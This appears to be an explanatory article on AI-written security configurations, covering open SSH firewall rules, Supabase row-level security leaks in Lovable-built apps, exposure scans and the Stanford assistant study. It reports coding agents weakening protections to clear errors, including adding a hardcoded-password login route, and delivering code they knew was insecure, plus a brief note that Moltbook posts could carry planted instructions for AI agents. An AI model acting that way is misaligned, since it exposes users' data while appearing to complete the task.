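# Trusting AI-written security and infrastructure configurations deployed by non-experts

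## What a security configuration is, and why a wrong one can look right

A configuration is the group of settings, separate from the program, that control how a computer system behaves and who can reach it. Two shops can run the same database software, and one can lose its customer list because a single setting left its database open to the internet. A misconfiguration is a setting like this, which the system accepts but which leaves it less protected than its owner intends.

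People used to work these settings out from manuals, tutorials and forum threads. Many now describe what they want to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT and paste the answer into a live system. Some use an agent, an AI system that runs the commands and applies the changes itself. Many of these people are non-experts, meaning they lack the training to judge whether the configuration they deploy is secure. Non-experts include many working programmers, who may write excellent software without ever having had to think about who can reach a server.

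### Five kinds of setting

A firewall rule sets which network addresses may connect to which ports of a machine, a port being a numbered entrance that belongs to one service. This one, in simplified form, admits everybody to port 443, where web servers offer encrypted pages:

```
allow tcp port 443 from 0.0.0.0/0
```

An ordinary (IPv4) internet address has 32 bits. The number after the slash in the rule's address is how many leading bits a visitor's address must share with it. A rule ending in /n therefore admits 2^(32−n) addresses, which is one address for /32, 256 for /24, and all 4.3 billion for /0.

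TLS is the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a server and proves the server's identity. On the web server nginx, one line lists the versions of the protocol that the server will accept:

```
ssl_protocols TLSv1.2 TLSv1.3;
```

If the owner adds an obsolete version to that list, modern browsers connect exactly as before.

Cloud providers control access to their services with IAM policies (the letters stand for identity and access management). Each policy lists which actions a user or program may take on which resources. The policy below lets a program read the files in one storage folder, or "bucket", and do nothing else:

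```
{ "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::reports/*" }
```

An asterisk in place of both the action and the resource lets the program do anything to everything in the account, and the program still reads its files without trouble. The narrow version follows the principle of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle in a 1975 paper, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a university security course.

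Row-level security works inside a database, where it decides which rows of a table a given visitor may read or change. In the database PostgreSQL, this rule limits customers to their own orders:

```
CREATE POLICY own_rows ON orders
  USING (customer = current_user);
```

The rule has no effect until a separate command turns on row-level security for the table, and the app looks the same if the owner forgets that command. Gaps in row-level rules let anyone read the databases of apps built with the AI tool Lovable.

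Infrastructure as code, finally, is a way of writing all of the above down. The owner describes servers, networks and permissions in text files, and a tool such as Terraform creates the real systems from them:

```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
  bucket = "acme-reports"
}
```

### A server that will not answer

Suppose someone rents a small Linux server from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and wants to log in by SSH, the standard protocol for typing commands on a distant machine. SSH uses port 22. A new server's firewall, which AWS calls a security group, lets in nobody from the internet until the owner adds a rule, so the login attempt hangs and then times out. The user describes the problem to an assistant, and the assistant supplies a command:

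```
aws ec2 authorize-security-group-ingress \
  --group-id sg-0123abcd --protocol tcp \
  --port 22 --cidr 0.0.0.0/0
```

The user applies the rule and tries again. The login works, and that was the only test the user had in mind.

A narrower rule would have passed as well. If the user's own address is 203.0.113.25, the command needs only a different ending:

```
  --port 22 --cidr 203.0.113.25/32
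```

AWS's *Authorize inbound traffic for your Linux instances* gives this form and a "My IP" menu option that fills in the address automatically. It also warns that 0.0.0.0/0 lets every IPv4 address reach the server by SSH, and tells readers to authorise only a specific address or range. A user connecting to the server can't tell the two rules apart. The broad one can even look better over time, because home internet providers occasionally change their customers' addresses, which locks the user out under the narrow rule but not under the broad one.

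The broad rule lets in attack traffic. For *The Behavior of Coordinated SSH Brute Force Attacks*, Nason (2026) ran a honeypot, a decoy machine that records attacks, on a home connection for about 100 days. In a quiet first week it logged 200 to 400 SSH login attempts a day, or one every four to seven minutes. Over the whole period it logged more than 20 million, with a peak above 300,000 in a day. These counts come from one decoy in one house and vary widely, so no single figure is a reliable estimate of typical traffic. Attackers also target other open ports. *Multi-Regional Cloud Honeynet Dataset (MURHCAD)* (Feito-Casares, Gómez-Talal and Rojo-Álvarez, 2026) recorded 132,425 attack events in 72 hours on four exposed cloud machines, most of them aimed at internet telephony, Windows file sharing and Telnet, an older remote-login service.

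Anyone who reaches the server through the open rule still has to get past the login, and guessing passwords won't work if the server accepts only cryptographic keys. But the rule removes one layer of protection, so the server's security now depends on whether and how the user secured its passwords and keys. That is risky when the user is not an expert.

Whether 0.0.0.0/0, which allows connections from any IPv4 address, is correct or a misconfiguration depends only on what the owner intends. AWS's *Security group rules for different use cases* recommends it for ports 80 and 443 on a public web server, since a shop wants visitors from everywhere, but limits SSH to the user's own computer or local network. The owner who wrote "I can't connect" never stated what they intended.

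### Why the mistake stays quiet

Somebody notices within minutes when a rule is too tight, because something they need stops working, but a rule that is too loose blocks nothing anyone tries, and the first sign of trouble may be a stranger using the system. Saltzer and Schroeder explained in 1975 that flaws that open unwanted paths "will not be noticed" in normal use, because normal use does not include attempts to go where one should not. They therefore argued for fail-safe defaults, in which a system refuses everyone except those the owner lists. A mistake in such a list tends to shut someone out, and people report that. AWS's empty security group follows this principle, but the assistant's one-line command undoes it.

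Late discovery does more harm here than with ordinary bugs. *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) uses the term "barn door property" for the fact that once a secret has been left unprotected, even briefly, no one can be sure an attacker has not already read it. Tightening the SSH rule a month later does not undo any access attackers gained in the meantime.

A careful user might run a checking tool before applying the change, but tools differ in what they catch. HashiCorp's *terraform validate command* describes Terraform's built-in check, which tests whether the files are "syntactically valid and internally consistent". A misspelt attribute name therefore fails, but a port open to the whole world passes. The machine-readable output reports the result in a field called "valid", which a non-expert could easily mistake for approval.

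A policy scanner compares a configuration with a list of security rules without running the configuration. Each violation it reports is called a finding, which may or may not be exploitable. Scanners easily detect the open SSH rule. Trivy rates it HIGH, under the rule that Aqua Security's *Security groups should not allow unrestricted ingress to SSH or RDP* describes. The corrected example on that page admits only 127.0.0.1/32, the address a machine uses to connect to itself, so a user who copied it would satisfy the scanner but still be unable to log in.

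AWS sells a check for the same mistake, called *restricted-ssh*, which treats a rule as compliant if its source range is anything other than 0.0.0.0/0 or its IPv6 equivalent. Read literally, that definition would pass 0.0.0.0/1, which is half of the internet. A simple check would have caught the mistake in the SSH example, but a clean result means only that the configuration broke none of the rules it was checked against.

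Ren (2026), in *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation*, turns the gap between working and secure into a quantity. An output shows "false security confidence" if it passes the functional test and fails the security test, and the rate is

$$\text{FSC rate} = \frac{\text{outputs that work and are insecure}}{\text{outputs that work}}$$

The definition divides by the number of configurations that work because users keep those and throw away the rest. Suppose two assistants each write 100 firewall rules. The first writes 90 that work, of which 45 are insecure, and the second writes 50 that work, of which 45 are insecure. Both have written 45 working but insecure rules out of 100, but the first assistant's users end up with an insecure rule half the time and the second's 90% of the time. Ren proposes this measure but doesn't report any results for it.

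Ren also separates out cases where scanners find nothing but an attack would succeed. Unlike the SSH rule, a row-level rule that compares the wrong column might well be such a case, because no general list of rules can specify which customer should own which row.

### What was already wrong before assistants

Configuration errors were a familiar security problem before AI. Whitten and Tygar cited one researcher's claim from the 1990s that such errors probably caused more than 90% of computer security failures, though the figure was a guess. In their own experiment, they gave novices 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with PGP 5.0, and most failed even though the program had an attractive interface. They attributed part of the difficulty to motivation, since people sit down to send mail or build a website and hope that their security is already working.

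People have long written open SSH rules too. Google Cloud advises its customers to block all traffic by default and allow only what they need, but the default network it gives them includes a rule, "default-allow-ssh", that opens port 22 to 0.0.0.0/0. Shaw (2026) observes in *Compared to What?* that loose network rules and over-broad roles are the main failures in infrastructure code, whether a person or a model wrote it.

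*The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a ranking by the non-profit security group OWASP, places misconfiguration second, up from fifth in 2021. Misconfiguration affected 3% of the applications tested. OWASP attributes the rise to software leaving more of its behaviour to configuration. AI assistants spread over the same years, but the ranking does not separate AI-written settings from the rest.

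AI assistants may remove steps that would otherwise help a user notice a mistake. A forum thread often has a second reply objecting to the first, and adapting a tutorial to one's own server requires at least a little reading. An assistant supplies a finished command with the right group number already in it. Trail of Bits' *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster* reports that ChatGPT 4o and Claude Sonnet, models from 2024, produced cloud code that worked but contained hard-coded passwords. The security firm complained that the people least able to see the problem are also the most likely to paste the output without reading it.

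The way models learn may also favor configurations that work but are insecure. Iha et al. (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, argue that code generation rewards output that runs and meets the literal request, while users usually leave their security needs unstated. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) reports consistent results across eight models, with 66% of outputs vulnerable when the request was ambiguous and 52% when it put security and functionality in open conflict. Those tasks involved program code, so the percentages do not carry over to firewall rules, but a request such as "I can't connect" is also very ambiguous.

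On the other side, an assistant can do something no tutorial can, which is to ask where the user will be connecting from.

### Three questions to keep apart

The question of whether to trust an AI-written configuration has three parts: how good the configuration is, what the user believes about it, and what the assistant says about it. The answers may not match, and a study may answer one part without answering the others.

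The quality of the configuration is the most familiar of these, and scanners, expert reviewers or simulated attacks can all measure it. Measuring the user's belief requires an experiment on people. Overconfidence means rating a configuration as more secure than it is, so measuring it requires both the user's rating and the configuration's actual security. Someone who knowingly opens port 22 to the world for an afternoon and then closes it has a loose rule but is not overconfident. The user in the SSH example has a loose rule and is also overconfident. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) warns of such unfounded trust among developers and points out that people use assistants to save time, so telling them to spend that time verifying the answer defeats the purpose.

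AI assistants often seem to give no warning when they write insecure configurations. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on infrastructure tasks chosen because they invite insecure answers. ChatGPT's output was insecure with no warning in 75% of cases and insecure with a warning in another 17%. For Gemini, the figures were 56% and 37%. A non-expert who pastes in a whole block of code may also miss a warning inside it. *Security of LLM-generated Code* quotes a comment that a model wrote beside its insecure code: "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!"

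An assistant is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it says of many rules that each is 90% likely to be safe, about nine in ten of them should be. Calibrated caution means warning, asking or insisting on a check in proportion to how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. A rule opening port 443 on a public web server needs no comment, while one opening port 22 needs either one question about the user's address or a sentence saying that it allows connections from anywhere. More warnings would not necessarily be better, because a user who saw the same paragraph of warnings on both rules could not tell which rule mattered.

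Researchers have measured models' confidence in their output much less than they have measured flaws in it. According to *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026), security benchmarks typically score each output as secure or insecure without measuring how confident the model was.

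## Lovable and Supabase: AI-built apps whose databases anyone could read

Row-level security has failed in thousands of recent apps, and most of the documented cases involve two companies, Lovable and Supabase. Lovable, a Stockholm company founded in 2023, lets people describe an app in plain language and has an AI model write and publish it, a practice called vibe coding. Supabase hosts the databases where many of those apps keep their users' data. From March 2025 onwards, researchers repeatedly found Supabase databases that a stranger could read without logging in, even though the apps using them worked normally.

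### How a stranger reaches the data

On a conventional website the browser never touches the database. It asks the site's own server for a page, and a program there works out what this visitor may see and fetches only that. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, likened this to delivering people's mail to their houses instead of letting them wander around the post office. Supabase lets developers do without that program, so the browser queries the database more or less directly:

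1. The app's JavaScript, which every visitor's browser downloads, contains the address of the database and a public key.
2. The browser sends a request with that key to Supabase's Data API, a service that turns web requests into database queries.
3. The database gives the request a role, which is "authenticated" if the visitor has logged in and "anon" if not.
4. It checks the role's grants, which are permissions for a table as a whole.
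5. It applies the table's row-level rules, if row-level security is on, and returns the rows that pass.

Anyone can copy the key out of the page and use it to request a whole table, where the app would have requested only one customer's rows. Supabase intends the key to be public. *Aikido*, Supabase's listing for a partner's security scanner, describes access through this key as expected and adds that such access is safe only with correct row-level security.

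Grants used to offer no protection here. As Supabase (2026) explains, a project with default settings let both roles read, add, change and delete rows in every new table in its standard "public" area. That left row-level security as the only barrier. Here are three versions of a table of customer orders:

```sql
-- No rules: anyone can read and change every row
create table orders (id bigint, user_id uuid, address text);
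```

```sql
-- Security is on, but the rule accepts every row for every reader
alter table orders enable row level security;
create policy "Enable read access for all users"
  on orders for select using (true);
```

```sql
-- Logged-in customers can read only their own rows
alter table orders enable row level security;
create policy "users can read their own rows"
  on orders for select to authenticated
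  using (auth.uid() = user_id);
```

The `using` clause is a test that the database runs on each row, and `auth.uid()` is the ID of the logged-in visitor. The rule that admits everyone, `using (true)`, is apparently common. *One query to audit the PostgreSQL row-level security* (Naryzhnykh, 2026) uses it, with the same label, in a demo app modelled on what Lovable and a similar tool, Bolt, generate. Naryzhnykh takes over such apps for a living. The same rule is correct for a product catalogue, which everybody should see. As with the open SSH port, the database can't detect whether the owner intended that access.

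PostgreSQL, the database underneath Supabase, has two behaviors that can mislead beginners. First, it lets a row through if any one of the table's ordinary rules accepts it, so adding the owner rule does not restrict access while the table still has `using (true)`. Second, a table with security switched on but no rules returns no rows to visitors and gives no error. The app's owner sees an empty screen and asks the assistant to fix it, and adding `using (true)` makes the data appear by letting every visitor read every row.

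The mistake doesn't show on the app's own screens. When a customer opens "My orders", the app usually requests only that customer's orders, so the screen looks the same with no rules, with the rule that admits everyone, and with the owner rule. The difference appears only when someone writes their own request to the database.

### CVE-2025-48757, the flaw that Lovable disputes

On 20 March 2025 Matt Palmer, an employee of Lovable's competitor Replit, found that he could read the email addresses of the roughly 500 users of Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn pages into personal websites. According to Albergotti, Palmer alerted Lovable's chief executive on X and says the company told him there was no issue. The next day he and a colleague, Kody Low, scanned 1,645 apps that Lovable featured on its site. In 170 of them, or about 10%, anyone could access information about the users,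 including names, financial details and secret keys for paid AI services.

Employees of Replit, a Lovable competitor, did this work, so the company had an interest in the result. The sample was also drawn from showcased apps, so the 10% figure is weak evidence about the average Lovable app. But an outside engineer working separately got similar results. In April 2025 he posted that he had found personal debts, home addresses and secret keys in several of the showcased sites in 47 minutes.

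The finding entered the public catalogue of software flaws in late May 2025 as CVE-2025-48757, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to the entry, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an insufficient row-level policy let outsiders read or write arbitrary tables of sites that Lovable generated. In an objection recorded in the entry, Lovable says that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data, but does not deny that the tables were open.

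Lovable had meanwhile added a scan that ran before an app went live. According to Palmer's report, the scan checked only whether access controls were switched on. Such a scan would catch the orders table with no rules but pass the one with `using (true)`, so an owner could have received a clean result for a completely readable table.

### Moltbook, and four rounds of repairs

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that was briefly famous in January 2026, had no row-level rules. Its founder said publicly that he had not written any of its code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, describes how the firm's researchers opened the site as ordinary visitors, found the public key in its JavaScript within minutes, and queried the database for three agents' names and secret tokens. The database returned the tokens, although with working rules it should have returned an empty list or an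 error.

About 4.75 million records were exposed. They included 1.5 million tokens, each enough to take over an agent's account, 35,000 email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained users' keys for OpenAI's services. The researchers also showed that outsiders could change the database by editing a live post. This was arguably worse than the leak because the site's readers are AI agents, and an attacker could have planted instructions in posts that thousands of them would then read.

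The repairs took nearly three hours and four rounds, with the security firm Wiz pointing out each remaining hole. Wiz first reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. The maintainer had secured three tables by 23:29 and four more by 00:13, but strangers could still edit posts until 00:44. Wiz then found three more open tables, and the maintainer finished securing them at 01:00. A founder working alone with an assistant might well have stopped after the first round, when the request that had leaked the tokens no longer worked.

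### How many apps were exposed

Several firms have since scanned far larger numbers of sites, and their headline figures measure different things.

The Hamburg security firm Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt published the largest study of Lovable apps in early November 2026. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the researchers found 159,041 Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of those, 24,664 sent database records to the browser on the first visit, before any login.

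MovilZona's *Grave problema de seguridad* (2026) wrongly reported this as 24,664 apps with open databases. A shop has to send its product list to people who haven't logged in, and a blog has to send its posts. Sending records on load shows that the database responds to visitors who haven't logged in, as it is supposed to, but not whether it sends them anything private.

To get closer to that, the researchers made further read-only requests with the same public key and ran a classifier over the results. Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, reports that it flagged roughly 4,000 apps as exposing sensitive data, and calls this 15.9% of every Lovable app using Supabase. The percentage doesn't fit that description:

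$$\frac{4{,}000}{34{,}545} \approx 11.6\% \qquad\qquad 0.159 \times 24{,}664 \approx 3{,}922$$

The 15.9% is almost certainly a share of the apps that sent records on load. The equivalent share of all the Supabase-backed projects is between 11% and 12%.

That number could be too high or too low. The classifier flagged an app only when it was at least 85% confident. If that confidence was well calibrated, no more than about 600 of the flags should be wrong, but neither account reports how often a person checked them. Cornelißen also relays the study's warnings that some of the email addresses it found (on 7,403 sites) were public contact details or test data, and that Common Crawl is not a representative sample of Lovable apps. Crissy Field sells security reviews, so it benefits when people are alarmed. The number could also be too low because the researchers counted only the data they actually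 retrieved, did not download whole databases, and left out apps that use Lovable's own newer database feature. Some of what they read was plainly not meant for the public, such as more than 1,000 records with passport numbers and 280,000 emails that one company had sent to its customers.

UpGuard, another security firm, looked more broadly in a September 2026 study. As *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (Antipov, 2026) describes, UpGuard collected about 300,000 domains that showed signs of using Supabase, took the public key from each site's code, and requested a table called "users". Where no such table existed, the error message sometimes named one that did. The researchers could read at least one table in 16,326 databases. They mostly looked at column names rather than contents, and the names suggested personal data in more than half of the databases (9,104, according to Abbi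 Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*).

A table with a "passport" column may hold only test entries, so UpGuard examined a few databases more closely. One, used by a service for adult content creators, held names, identity document details and payment data for 65,467 users. Another, from a business that helps people move to Canada, stored 884 customer passwords in plain text.

*Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that UpGuard blames apps designed by AI coding agents for the 16,326 open databases. AI agents surely set up some of them. But UpGuard selected sites by their use of Supabase, which plenty of professional developers also use, so we can't tell from the count how many of the databases an AI set up.

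The count that the Israeli firm Red Access published in May 2026 concerns a different setting, which controls whether the whole app is public. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the firm found 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify, about 5,000 of them with sensitive corporate data. Some of the tools made apps public by default. Axios reporters confirmed several cases, including one that exposed internal financial information from a Brazilian bank. Base44 replied that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose, and that Red Access had withheld the addresses Base44 would need to check the rest. TheRouter's *AI-Coded Apps from Lovable, Replit, Base44 Expose Corporate Data on Open Web* instead gives 5,000 as the total number of exposed apps, and says only about 40% of those held sensitive information.

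Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) covers apps that all used Supabase. The 98% in the title counts apps with any flaw, however minor, while 173 sites (16%) had a critical flaw and 39 had fully readable tables.

| Who scanned | Reported by | What they checked | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer and Low, 2025 | Albergotti | 1,645 apps featured by Lovable | 170 exposing user information | 10.3% |
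| Red Access, 2026 | Axios | 380,000 public assets from four tools | about 5,000 with sensitive corporate data | 1.3% |
| Symbiotic Security, 2026 | Symbiotic Security | 1,072 vibe-coded apps using Supabase | 39 with fully readable tables | 3.6% |
| UpGuard, 2026 | Antipov | about 300,000 domains using Supabase | 16,326 databases with a readable table | 5.4% |
| Crissy Field, 2026 | Cornelißen, Ganglani | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | about 4,000 flagged as sensitive | 11.6% |

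Cornelißen mentions a much higher figure from a May 2026 check of 670 German websites, in which Christopher Helm found nearly half of the Supabase databases open. The samples and definitions differ too much to average the numbers or read a trend into them. A reasonable working estimate, with a wide margin, is that about one in ten Lovable apps on Supabase exposes private data, which would be a very high rate for a mistake that a stranger can exploit with a web browser.

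### Would professionals have done better?

None of these scans included a comparison group, so they can't settle the question. The ideal study would use the same scanner on Supabase apps written by professionals and on vibe-coded ones of similar size and age. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

Leaks of this type predate vibe coding. In 2025 the dating-safety app Tea leaked about 72,000 images, including some 13,000 selfies and identity photos. In *Official statement from Tea on their data leak*, Willison traces the leak to an old, unprotected storage folder on Firebase, a Google service similar to Supabase. The data dated from before February 2024.

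The most thorough audit of vibe-coded apps so far is *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). The researchers collected 9,041 open-source projects from Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and Lovable, keeping only those in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They drew 200 at random from those that were live on the web. Four AI audits of each app produced 11,150 reports. The researchers removed duplicates, tested whether each flaw was exploitable, and counted only flaws that two human reviewers agreed on, which left 1,186. They found at least one flaw in 91% of the apps, and 64% had broken access control, meaning that somebody could see or do things they shouldn't.

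OWASP reports broken access control in 3.74% of the applications in its own data. Deng and colleagues print that figure in the same table as the 64% for vibe-coded applications, which is about 17 times as high, but they warn against comparing the two directly because the datasets differ so much in scope and method. Four AI audits with access to the source code will find many flaws that ordinary testing misses, and would presumably find many in professional software too.

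Over half of the flaws (55.5%) broke a security rule that the user had never stated, such as checking permissions on the server. Another 8.4% appeared when an agent fixed a visible error by weakening a protection. In one app, for example, an agent got around a Supabase login error by adding a second login route with a fixed password in the code. Only 11% of the flaws were in configuration files, but row-level rules are written in SQL and may well have been counted as backend code.

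The researchers also tested how often the flaws would recur. They restored 70 projects to the point just before a flaw appeared and had an agent based on a 2026 OpenAI model repeat the task, three times under each of eight setups. With a short request like one a non-expert would write, the same flaw returned in 54 of 210 runs, or 26%. Using a more powerful model made no difference, but adding that the code should be ready for production reduced the rate to 11%, and giving the agent a set of security instructions reduced it to 12%.

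A detailed technical prompt raised the rate to 46%, apparently because the agent followed the details literally and used its own judgement less. This is a risk for anyone who adds technical terms they only half understand to a request. In 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a flaw, the agent recognised the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix.

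No one knows how many of the people behind these apps are non-experts. Deng and colleagues cite Lovable's own figures of more than eight million users and over 100,000 new apps a day in early 2026, but these don't separate people with training from people without. The scans covered only the databases, so they don't show what the owners believed about them. Presumably hardly anyone would knowingly publish customers' passport numbers, so most owners of the worst cases were probably overconfident, but no one has measured this.

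### New defaults for new tables

Lovable has expanded its security checks since 2025. Cornelißen describes a "quick scan" that runs automatically when an app goes live and looks for problems including missing access rules. A more thorough "deep scan" runs only if the user starts it from the security page, which a non-expert with a working app has little reason to do. Lovable states that the scans do not guarantee security.

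Supabase changed its defaults. It now switches on row-level security for tables that people create through its dashboard, but as Antipov points out, AI agents and other outside tools often create tables by other routes, where that protection may not apply. A bigger change, introduced gradually for new projects from 30 May 2026, makes a new table unreachable through the Data API until somebody explicitly grants access to it. Existing projects were to follow on 30 October, and according to Abbi Labs they did. Supabase explained that in its early days a human reviewed each change and turned on the rules, whereas agents and scripts now create many tables without anyone reading the result.

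This is a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, because a missing grant produces an error. It should protect tables that the app never reads from the browser, such as a log or a backup copy that an agent made and left behind.

It does much less for the tables that an app does read from the browser. Those need a grant, and once they have one, row-level security is again the only barrier. The new error message may even mislead agents. It contains the exact command that would grant the missing access, for example to the "anon" role, and Supabase presents this as a way for agents to correct themselves. Supabase tells developers to treat the grant, the switch for row-level security and the rule as one unit, but the message includes only the grant. An agent that ran only the suggested command would make every row of the table readable, as under the old default.

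The change also leaves existing tables as they were. Every database in the UpGuard and Crissy Field studies that was open in September stayed open unless its owner or an adviser closed it. Both firms gathered their data before 30 October, so neither study can show whether the new default is working.

### Who should have closed the database

Lovable holds that the builder is responsible, and tells users in its documentation to make sure their app meets the security requirements of its purpose. This position has some merit, because only the builder knows whose data the app holds and who should see it. Albergotti adds that since the early web, liability for leaks has fallen on online services rather than on the tools used to build them. Similarly, Cornelißen warns teams running such apps that under European data protection law, an exposure of personal data may be a breach they must report within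 72 hours of learning of it.

But Lovable told its users in an April 2025 thread that a website built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", and that the company would help them even if they knew nothing about security. Albergotti considers this a worse mistake than the flaw itself. A customer who reads that promise has good reason not to hire a security reviewer, although Lovable suggested a human review for sensitive data in the same thread.

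Deng and colleagues call the general problem "responsibility misalignment". The agent makes nearly all of the design decisions, but the user is still responsible for reviewing them, despite having taken little part and often being unable to judge them. Dor Zvi, the chief executive of Red Access, told Axios that his mother builds things with Lovable and that he doesn't expect her to think about role-based access.

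Amjad Masad, who runs Replit, has argued both that tools should protect users from accidental exposure and that users are responsible for their own settings. In 2025, discussing Lovable's flaw, he said that novices could not be expected to audit low-level security settings and that a tool that makes publishing easy should make accidental exposure hard. A year later, when Red Access listed Replit among the tools behind exposed apps, he answered that users choose whether an app is public and can change it with one click. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a public/private switch is much easier to understand than a row-level rule. But if the switch is set to public by default, it exposes people who never think to look for it.

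Supabase's share of the blame is harder to settle. Ganglani argues that the database worked exactly as designed, and that the design is a trap for people who don't know about it. Alex Stamos, then chief information security officer at the security company SentinelOne, told Albergotti that apps should not let users reach the database directly, and that the odds of doing it correctly are "extremely low". Many developers do manage it, and the documentation explains how. But the old default relied on a knowledgeable person reading every change, and Supabase now accepts that this often doesn't happen.

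The platform's duty is clearest when the fault is in its own systems. OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026) describes a case from April 2026 in which broken authorisation in Lovable's service exposed chat histories and customer records from thousands of projects. Customers could not have prevented the exposure by writing better row-level rules. Lovable denied that it was a data breach.

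For the ordinary cases, the strongest argument against leaving the matter to builders is that they are unlikely to find the hole themselves. Cornelißen advises them to test the app with an account that should have no access. A non-expert would naturally log in as a second user and click around, and would see nothing wrong because the app's screens request only that user's rows. To find the hole, they would have to copy the public key and query the database directly. Lovable could run that test automatically before every publication, using two invented users, and ask the builder in plain words whether strangers should be able to see the data it returned.

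## The Stanford experiment: programmers who were less secure and more confident

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues ran the best-known study of how secure programmers think their code is, at Stanford University in 2022. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), they report that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Nobody has asked the owners of the exposed Lovable apps how secure they thought their databases were.

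### Five tasks and 47 people

The researchers recruited students at two large US universities and professionals from four companies. Of the 47 people in the final analysis, 66% were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% were professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to work with an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. Everybody could search the web and had up to two hours.

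The assistant was codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that continues whatever text it receives. Participants typed a prompt into a side panel and copied what they wanted from the reply, which was code with no explanation or warning.

Two of the researchers listed every mistake in the answers, ranked the mistakes by severity, and used the ranking to define "secure", "partially secure" and "insecure" for each task. Two raters then graded each answer. The percentages below leave out the intermediate grades, as well as answers that didn't run or that the raters couldn't judge.

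| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

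The gap was widest for encryption. Assisted participants more often used a trivial cipher, such as one that swaps each letter for another, which encrypts and decrypts correctly but protects nothing. Ren's false security confidence rate, the share of working answers that are insecure, was 55% for assisted participants (12 of 22) and 9% for the other group (1 of 11).

Long experience did not always prevent mistakes. One participant, who had programmed for 48 years and taken a security class, received code that used a sound cipher but did not return the authentication tag, a value that lets the recipient detect tampering. He assumed the tag wasn't needed and submitted the code.

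In the signing task, the assistant tended to choose a library whose documentation warned that it was insecure. People who copied the code had no reason to open the documentation. One of them used an error message to find and add a missing line, wrote tests to check that signing worked, and submitted the answer when they passed. In the folder task, the assistant's code typically checked only that a file's path began with "/safedir". A path such as "/safedir/../secret" passes that check but leads outside the folder.

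The database result is uncertain because the paper gives two different figures for how many unassisted participants wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, a flaw that would let an attacker slip database commands into a student's name. The text gives 7%, or one person, and reports a significant difference from the assisted group (p = 0.041). The results table gives 21%, or three people, which would make the p-value about 0.3 and leave no evidence of a difference.

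The overall evidence of harm is also weaker than the abstract's phrase "significantly less secure code" suggests. When the researchers pooled the five tasks and adjusted for security classes, student status and years of programming, the assistant's effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). In the same analysis, no single task met the threshold after correction for multiple tests. The significant results come from comparing particular grades or mistakes on particular tasks. The unassisted group had 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points of that group's results.

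### Who felt secure

After each task, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I think I solved this task securely". The assisted group's average rating was higher on all five tasks, including the four where it gave fewer secure answers. These averages don't mean that most assisted participants thought their code was secure.

Perry and colleagues also compared ratings among participants whose answers were insecure. On the encryption task, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. This gap is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks, because only two unassisted participants had an insecure answer on that task and the 2.0 apparently comes from them alone.

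The assisted group also rated how much they had trusted the assistant to produce secure code. On all five tasks, those who wrote secure answers had trusted it less on average. For the folder task, the average rating was 1.5 among people with secure answers and 4.0 among those with insecure ones. For signing, the averages were 1.0 and 3.53. The secure groups were again tiny, with four assisted participants on the folder task and one on signing. The pattern across all five tasks is more persuasive than either pair of averages, though the paper gives no significance tests for the ratings.

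About 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had written. Participants who used the assistant's last reply as their next prompt, which can carry a mistake forward, gave secure answers less often. Those with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's encryption code, while the others copied 22%. On the database task, the figures were 7% and 25%. One participant said of JavaScript, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did".

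People who changed the model's temperature, a setting that controls how varied its output is, also did better. On the encryption task, 20% of them gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who didn't change it. Perry and colleagues couldn't tell whether the setting itself helped or whether more capable users were more likely to change it. Likewise, a weaker programmer may both trust the assistant more and write worse code, so making people more suspicious would not necessarily make their code safer.

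### Why "Lost at C" found little harm

A New York University team ran a similar experiment at about the same time and came to a much milder conclusion. In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, half of them with an assistant. Three of the researchers spent 22 hours reading the submissions together and marking the bugs.

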